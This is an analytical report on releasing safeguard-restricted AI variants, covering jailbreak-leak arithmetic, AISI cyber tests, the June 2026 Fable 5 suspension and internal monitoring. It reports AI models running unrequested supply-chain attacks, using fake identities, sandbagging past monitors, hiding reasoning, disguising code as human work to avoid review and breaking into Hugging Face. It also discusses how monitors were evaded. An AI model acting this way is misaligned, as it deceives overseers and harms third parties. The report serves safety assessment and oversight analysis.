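Adding classifiers to a model without changing its weights cannot make it more capable. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, so its variant Fable 5 was below it too. But Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as over CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, so that reasoning could not be used to show that Fable 5 was below it. The case for Fable 5 on CB-1 had to rest on its safeguards.

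### How a leak in the safeguards changes the risk

Suppose an attacker gets past the classifiers with probability q on each attempt. If f is the fallback model's success rate at the attacker's task and m is the full model's, the attacker's expected success rate is

(1 − q) · f + q · m.

On the Firefox 147 test, Opus 4.8 scored 8.8% and Mythos 5 scored 88.4%. Opus 4.8 would probably score lower in real use, because Anthropic turned off its safeguards for the test.

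| Chance of getting through per attempt (q) | Expected success per attempt | Chance of reaching the full model at least once in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 16.8% | over 99.9% |

At q = 1%, the variant looks almost exactly as safe as Opus 4.8 on average, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching Mythos 5 at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

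On this test, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly, even without a leak. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8.8% chance of success, give about a 60% chance of getting a working exploit from Opus 4.8 alone. A leak matters much more for a task that Opus 4.8 can never do, because then f is zero and the attacker can succeed only by reaching the full model. Testers checking premise 2, that the variant gives outsiders no more than an accepted model does, should therefore concentrate on tasks that the full model can do and the accepted model always fails.

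Attackers also differ in skill, which a single value of q doesn't show. An average of 1% could mean that everyone reaches the full model once in 100 attempts, or that one expert always reaches it and the other 99 people never do. If the expert publishes a universal jailbreak, q rises toward 1 for everyone who copies it until the developer fixes the weakness.

### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak can show

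The public bug bounty on safeguards like Fable 5's produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

With T = 1,000, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the rate was no more than about 3 per 1,000 comparable hours, or one every 330 hours. That is a weak guarantee, because at that maximum rate, ten people each working 40 hours a week would have about a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in their first week. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it was below one per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a success.

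Even the weak guarantee holds only if the testers' hours were comparable to a real attacker's. The formula assumes a constant rate of discovery, whereas a serious attacker builds on earlier failures. Five experts working 200 hours each would probably get further than 1,000 people working one hour each. The participants also attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The calculation also assumes that anyone who found a universal jailbreak reported it instead of keeping it secret or selling it.

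Anthropic estimated the number of hours from about 100,000 attempts, which works out at 36 seconds each. If the testers spent only 500 hours, the upper limit doubles to 6 per 1,000.

Specialists appear to accomplish much more per hour. In December 2025 the UK government reported that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a large improvement, but still far less than 1,000 hours.

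### Retraining a model as an attacker would

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it has to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrains it to cause harm. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called their method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find. The retrained models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level in both fields.

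A developer can test the larger of two models under worst-case conditions and treat the result as an upper bound on the smaller one's risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal review group agreed the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached the High capability threshold even after fine-tuning with the company's own advanced training methods. Few attackers could have trained it better at the time. But the weights stay available while training methods improve, so the result is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do in 2028.

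OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models. This comparison is less reassuring than the one with o3, because it could allow risk creep.

A developer could use the same test on a variant with a missing capability, although OpenAI did not train gpt-oss as a weakened version of an over-threshold model. It is the right test for a filtered or unlearned model, because low scores before retraining are weak evidence of low risk. Outsiders can repeat it on gpt-oss because they have the weights, though OpenAI sensibly kept its maliciously trained versions private.

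### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI measures full models more than variants. In one cyber exercise, it ran seven models a total of 122 times with internet access and the developers' classifiers switched off, to match what a capable human attacker could do.

AISI ran its hardest test, Zero Energy, without internet access. The test simulates a company network with separate corporate, management and research sections, and the attacker has to gain control of the research section. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test.

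In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 78% (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected services directly, that some Windows protections were off, and that nobody responded to the intrusion. However, AISI regards its results as a minimum, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

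OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both points can be true, because AISI measured m and OpenAI was describing q. On this network, m is close to 1 and the older model's success rate is close to zero, so an attacker's chance of success with the public version is roughly the chance of getting the whole attack past the safeguards.

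Long attacks may have only a small chance of finishing without a block. If an attack takes 300 steps and the safeguards have a 99% chance of missing each step, independently of the others, only about 5% of such attacks would finish (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A jailbreak that works on every step would remove the protection that comes from having many steps.

AISI also tested whether the models would attack without being asked. In a simulation with the classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply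 telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. It still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to restrict it to a list of local systems.

OpenAI's honeypot tests had ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order, and Astra made no attacks in them. Both results can be correct because the tests differed. On 9 September, before AISI published its findings, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's results illustrate why a developer finding no attacks in its own tests is not enough for premise 4.

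### Whether models recognise tests

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its supply-chain results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would in real use, so the results could err in either direction. Astra might attack more freely when nothing seems real, or more cautiously when the situation looks like a test.

Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos 5 in several ways, including two measures based on the model's internal activations and one based on asking the model afterwards how likely it thought the session was to be a test. All the measures could distinguish tests from real work, but they agreed only weakly with one another. Anthropic then suppressed three activation patterns linked to awareness. Suppressing one of them modestly increased misbehaviour such as accepting an authorisation the model could not verify. Some meaningless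 control patterns had effects of similar size, so the experiment is only weak evidence that awareness improves the model's behaviour in tests.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would distort measurements of dangerous ability more directly. Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 transcripts of such tests for sandbagging, and researchers reviewed the nine with the most suspicious scores. Two came from a task in which the helpful-only version had to design DNA fragments that could get past DNA manufacturers' checks. Its written reasoning included an intention not to try too hard to evade them. In six others, it considered refusing but then did the work. Anthropic found no worrying sandbagging by the final Mythos 5 and thinks the hesitation barely affected its biology results.

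That is plausible, but the check works best when a model writes its intentions down. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. A clean transcript from Astra is therefore weaker evidence than one from an older model. The finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted, and in OpenAI's tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

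Weak elicitation can cause the same error without any intent. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could carry out sabotage while a monitor read its reasoning. The model almost never succeeded with the standard prompt, but an automated search found a prompt that raised its success rate to 9.2%. A developer that underestimates the full model for any of these reasons may also misjudge later models that it assesses using an inherited bound.

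### Why misuse safeguards barely change alignment risk

Fable 5's classifiers look for dangerous subjects. If the model quietly weakened a customer's safety experiment during an ordinary programming job, they would probably find nothing to block. Anthropic accordingly treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, depending on which model answers. If 5% of the work goes to Opus 4.8, the risk from the model's own behaviour is

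0.95 · r_M + 0.05 · r_O,

where r_M and r_O are the risks per unit of work from Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Even if Opus 4.8 were perfectly safe, the fallback would remove only a twentieth of the risk.

General release added two pathways to harm that Anthropic also had to assess. One is that the model could sabotage research at other leading AI developers. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 is unlikely to have consistent goals that would lead to this, though it might make occasional attempts in unusual situations. The classifier for AI research, a safeguard against misuse, also reduces this alignment risk a little by giving those companies less reason to use Fable 5 for AI research. Anthropic rates monitoring as a weak protection because it sees much less of what the model does at other companies than at its own.

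The other pathway involves major governments, where a misaligned model could influence what information officials receive or exploit flaws in critical systems. Anthropic expects governments to adopt AI cautiously and give it limited powers. Anthropic could not fully rule out that an outsider had planted hidden behaviour in the model by tampering with its training data, though it has seen no successful attack of this kind.

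Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not significantly increase the risk from either pathway compared with Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale. But its view that the model would behave much the same when working for another developer or a government rests on a few checks it calls "very lightweight". When AISI gave Mythos 5 transcripts in which the AI had already begun to compromise research, the model continued the sabotage more often than earlier models had. Anthropic gave this result little weight because Mythos 5 had not chosen those first steps itself.

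Some unauthorised actions look like misuse. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block supply-chain attacks like Astra's, whether or not a user asked for them. Cyber classifiers can therefore restrain a model that starts hacking on its own, but they offer little protection against one that gives officials misleading advice.

### Who checks, and with what access

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main outside checks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differed a good deal in the access testers had.

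| Tester | What the tester had | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| METR | API access to a pre-release Mythos 5, plus a little extra information from Anthropic | The upper limit of its ability to automate research |
| AISI, testing abilities | Early versions of Mythos 5, and pre-release Astra models with cyber safeguards off | How much the Astra models would help a human attacker |
| AISI, testing safeguards | The launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, for a short time | Whether a complete long attack could get through with more work |

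METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also retested Fable 5 in connection with the model's June suspension.

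These checks mostly measure either the full model or the safeguards. To measure the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one outside team would need to run the same tasks on both and have months, rather than days, to attack Fable 5's classifiers. The team would also need good security, because a model without safeguards can do harm from a tester's computers as well as the developer's. AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during one of its routine cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations.

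## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a US government order took the model off the market worldwide. This is the only known case in which a government has disputed the claimed safety of a reduced variant. The dispute was mainly about premise 2 of the release argument, that the variant gives outsiders no more than a model already judged acceptable would. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much of the full model, Mythos 5, this exposed.

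### From launch to suspension

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and got it to reveal information about software flaws, despite safeguards meant to block such information.

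*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. A person cited in POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

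Accounts of the next day conflict more sharply. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to work with it. A person close to Anthropic said the government had simply given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and had provided no details of the threat.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that when Amodei realised the order would have this effect, Lutnick told him this was the goal.

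The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question does not receive its weights or code, so it is hard to call this a "release". A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

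The government restored the full model, Mythos 5, first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to approved organisations, which Quartz (2026) reports were roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, approved organisations could use the full model while nobody could use the reduced variant. The government evidently trusted a list of approved users more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers.

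### How much of the full model leaked

Officials spoke of the bypass as if it had exposed Mythos itself. One official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken "Mythos", and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

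This reading is reasonable, because a user who gets past all of Fable 5's safeguards can use the abilities of Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had considered the model without safeguards too dangerous for general release. If people could easily get around the safeguards, the government had good reason to worry about Fable 5 too.

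Anthropic examined what Amazon's researchers had obtained and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. The company concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. It said Fable 5 had only answered requests within its safety margin, which are probably harmless but normally blocked as a precaution.

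Anthropic's tests, if sound, are a good response to concerns about the reported outputs, but they leave open what else the same technique could have produced. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do cannot show whether a bypass reaches abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Running Fable 5 with the bypass on the Firefox 147 test, where Mythos 5 had far outscored Opus 4.8, could have helped settle this. A score close to Mythos 5's would have justified the government's fear, while one near Opus 4.8's would have strongly supported Anthropic. Neither side published such a test.

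Anthropic's interpretation fits the public evidence better. The bypass reportedly produced ordinary defensive work, and AISI's specialists had not been able to get Fable 5 to complete a long attack reliably. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and a bypass that works on easy tasks might be extended to harder ones with more work.

The government also applied its own reading inconsistently. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If the test is the underlying model's ability, no classifier could make Fable 5 acceptable, because a classifier leaves that ability unchanged. Yet the government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic improved its classifiers, so it did accept that safeguards could make a difference.

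The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Better classifiers on Fable 5 would not have addressed such access. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Either account would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners and which lacked the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

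### What each side published

The government published no technical evidence. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). A White House official told POLITICO that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". A US official later told Axios that the government had done its own tests. Both claims are unconfirmed because they come from unnamed officials and nobody has released the results.

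The lack of published results does not necessarily mean that the results were weak. The Center for AI Safety notes that in early June, before Fable 5 launched, officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its model evaluations. Amazon has not published its researchers' paper either and declined to discuss what it had told the government.

Anthropic published more, but mainly conclusions. It named the models it had compared but did not provide transcripts or the number of attempts. Its account also changed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the night of the order, described a small number of minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic did not mention the code that demonstrated an exploit until 30 June. The code matters to the dispute because writing exploits is closer to an attack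 than finding flaws is, even if weaker models could have written the same code.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, appears to be the only outside specialist who read Amazon's paper at the time. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used software with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. In her view, the model did the kind of finding, fixing and testing that defenders need every day, and the researchers needed several manual steps to get their results.

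According to an interview in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had chosen her to review the paper, though she said it was not paying her. She and other security professionals also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The others had not read the paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what Amazon had found.

Moussouris reported that the researchers had also tested Mythos and an Opus model, so their paper may already contain part of the comparison both sides were arguing about. Publishing the results with the prompts removed would let outsiders see whether Fable 5 had helped more than Opus, without revealing the technique.

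### The added classifier and CAISI's judgement

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA decided that the company's first changes were not good enough, and it had to make more. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

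The 99% figure covers one known technique. It does not show how often the classifier would stop a reworded version, which a serious attacker would try next.

Requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already found could identify the same flaws. By Anthropic's reasoning, the classifier therefore removed very little danger, since the user might get similar help from Opus 4.8. The classifier is more useful if the government was right that the technique could have led to the full abilities of Mythos 5, because a request answered by Opus 4.8 cannot reach them.

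Anthropic said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defence, and this partly came true. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted and complained that Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions. The biology blocks probably had another cause, because the classifier targets cybersecurity and Fable 5 had launched with broad biology safeguards. In September, Anthropic let users of Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, which permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

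Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine also attributes the description to Anthropic, and CAISI's results are not public. The judgement is consistent with CAISI's rejection of the first fix, since strong safeguards can still let one technique through. But if CAISI did consider the original safeguards that strong, Amazon's finding was weak evidence that they had failed in general.

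It is also unclear how much the classifier influenced the decision to lift the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time that officials had not made clear which changes or assurances persuaded them. Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* reports that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

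Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to some of its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. Premise 4 requires tests that outsiders can trust, so this would be an improvement on tests run mainly by the developer. The public and other researchers would benefit less if the government kept the results secret.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

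The two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. Anthropic began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to find its level. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, using accounts from Anthropic and Moussouris. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris thought the technique was easy.

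| Criterion | What raises the score | The reported bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets help beyond what existing tools and models provide | None, if weaker public models could do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It worked on several flaws, but Anthropic considers it narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs little effort or skill with AI models | Mixed: simple requests, but several manual steps |
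| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, since the press described it within days |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, and its other factors are not scored. By Anthropic's account, the finding that led to a worldwide suspension therefore belongs at the bottom of the scale, however easy the technique was to find and use. If the same technique could have produced exploits that only Mythos 5 can write, capability gain could score as high as 4, and the high score for discoverability would also count. The scale helps clarify the disagreement, but resolving it would require a test on harder tasks.

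Anthropic also had an interest in how the scale turned out, because it published the draft just after losing three weeks of sales over a finding that would probably rate zero on the draft scale. Amazon's involvement makes the scale somewhat more credible. The rules also limit how far a company can play down a problem, because reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They could raise it if, for example, a narrow technique had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if no quick fix existed.

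The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious. IT Brief New Zealand explains that the same behaviour now counts as no gain, because ordinary scanners and existing models can find the flaw. Lowering the score is sensible when defenders have already fixed their software. It is less reassuring when the score falls only because another company has released an equally dangerous model. This is the same risk creep that can weaken premise 2.

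Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposed CJS scale with CVSS, a long-established system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Anthropic published the CJS scale in July, calling it an early draft and asking for feedback and criticism.

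## Using the full model inside the company

A jailbreak scale covers only what outsiders can get from a model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively for their own work before its launch without needing a jailbreak, and a thief might reach the servers that hold its weights. Premise 5 of the release argument requires the developer to keep the full model safe by other means.

Five risks remain when the public gets only a weakened version. Someone may steal the full model's weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may do harm without anyone asking it to. The company may also use the full model to speed up AI research in secret, and the gap between what the company and everyone else can do may widen.

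### Theft of the weights

Anthropic designed its current security level, ASL-3, to stop most criminal gangs, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview, excludes from its scope states with new methods of attack and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic kept the same security level for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that a determined state could have "a significant chance" of reaching that model's unrestricted biological abilities, but gave no figure. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model.

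The defences are still substantial. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the company limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Anthropic says the weights take up several terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, a 2-terabyte file would take about 2.3 days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. But an intruder may not need to copy anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Apollo Research, also lists the threat of an intruder secretly running jobs on the company's own computers.

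Releasing a variant does not reduce the risk of theft and may increase it. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and serving the public probably means running them on many more machines than internal use would. A variant with a missing capability is safer in this respect because the developer can put the weakened weights on the servers that handle public traffic and keep the full ones in a few well-guarded places.

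### Misuse by insiders

AI companies often give researchers helpful-only versions of their models. Stix and colleagues warn that a rogue employee could misuse such a model directly or tamper with the training of its successor. A hidden loyalty planted in one model could then pass to later models.

Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop. It defines them by access rather than skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not claim that ASL-3 would stop the employees best placed to take the weights. The April report on Mythos Preview also leaves out deliberate misuse, because it covers harm that the model causes by itself.

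The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have access. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing the model in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5% with 1,000 people (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 0.5% with 50. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend levels of access based on what each employee needs, possibly with security clearances.

Releasing a weakened version to the public doesn't change the insider risk at the company. Giving vetted customers access to the full model adds to that risk, because each customer has insiders of its own.

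### The Hugging Face intrusion and the restrictions on Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in did not involve an outsider misusing a product. The models responsible were unreleased, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 2026).

OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. If so, a version released to customers with those safeguards would have been safer than the one OpenAI ran internally. The incident is the clearest evidence against premise 5, because the harm reached another company even though the public had no access to the models.

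OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer.

The pause on some internal Astra work, announced on 7 August, came on top of this, although Astra had played no part in the intrusion. The security requirements that OpenAI set for that work included:

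- isolated test environments, with limits on the networks and tools the model can reach;
- stronger protection and encryption of the weights;
- monitoring of all the work Astra does as an agent, including during training and testing, with a security response that can interrupt it.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. It also reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

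The halt was partial, because work that met the requirements could continue. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed Astra's Critical rating. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI alone decided which work met the requirements. It promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing Astra's capabilities, which is different from having them check the company's own controls.

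### How well a company can watch its own model

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives an unusually detailed account of internal monitoring. Staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work, often with little human involvement. It could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was worried about. These were:

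- doing deliberately poor work across many safety research tasks;
- sabotaging particular safety projects;
- hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit;
- poisoning the training data of future models;
- copying itself out of the company;
- running unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers.

The main monitor was an older model, Opus 4.6, which read records of Mythos Preview's work afterward. It covered most of what Mythos Preview did as an agent, but not reinforcement learning or most tests. The version that read whole conversations flagged about 1% of the traffic it saw, and further filters cut this to roughly 50 records a week, few enough for people to read.

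The system alerted researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions, but it missed two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of running jobs. The monitor had flagged both, but a later filter removed them, probably because it screened mainly for signs of sabotage.

A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the monitor. The best strategy a person devised escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic already knew of weaknesses more severe than any the METR tester discovered, but thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them because it had no information about them. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring relied significantly on "security by obscurity".

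Anthropic also argued that a model which attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitor another chance to catch it. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p, independently. The chance of exactly one attack is

P(1) = n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. Anthropic concluded that even in this worst case, there is about a 63% chance that the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

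The calculation is correct but does not establish Anthropic's point, because the 63% includes the 37% chance of no attack at all. When there is at least one attack, there is exactly one about 58% of the time. If the monitor has an 80% chance of catching each attack, it misses a single attack 20% of the time but misses both of two attacks only 4% of the time. Anthropic's argument therefore works for a model that attacks fairly often, but much less well for one that attacks very rarely. Catching an attack afterwards also helps little if the damage is permanent.

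Anthropic had other reasons for rating the overall risk as very low. It found no sign that the model had hidden long-term aims, and its staff checked important work instead of trusting the model. But it admitted to mistakes in its training, monitoring, testing and security, and said that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

Mythos 5 was such a model. Its written reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In one case from internal use, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's monitors for Astra and Anthropic's monitors both read the model's reasoning, so hidden or misleading reasoning would make both less effective.

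Blocking customers' questions about viruses or hacking does not address any of these dangers. Releasing a variant with the same weights can help a little, because customers notice and report odd behaviour. Anthropic learns about problems from user feedback, emails and social media, and a fault that appears in Fable 5 may also affect Mythos 5.

### Faster research and a wider gap

A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build a better one. Stix and colleagues argue that automating the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, could eventually be worth more to a company than selling access to its models. The company would then have a reason to release less, both to keep its tools from competitors and to hide how far ahead it was.

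The releases of 2026 do not fit that prediction very well, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling models close to their best. The research did speed up. In June, Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI, but by November it had disclosed meeting its threshold for automated research.

Releasing a variant does not slow this research, and may speed it up because the income pays for more chips. But a release also gives outsiders some idea of what the company can do. If the company released nothing, competitors, governments and the public would have less warning of how quickly its internal models were improving.

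Releasing a variant clearly reduces only one risk, the gap between the AI available to the company and the AI available to the public. Fable 5 almost closed this gap outside biology and cybersecurity, but the gap reopens whenever the company trains a better model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. An Anthropic mathematician has used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

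A six-month lead in mathematics mostly affects who publishes first. Stix and colleagues are more concerned about a lead in abilities that bring economic or political power. They worry that a company could gain so much power unnoticed that democratic institutions could not respond in time. This is a forecast, and nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to it, but releasing a variant without the most powerful abilities would do little to prevent it.

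### What the rules require

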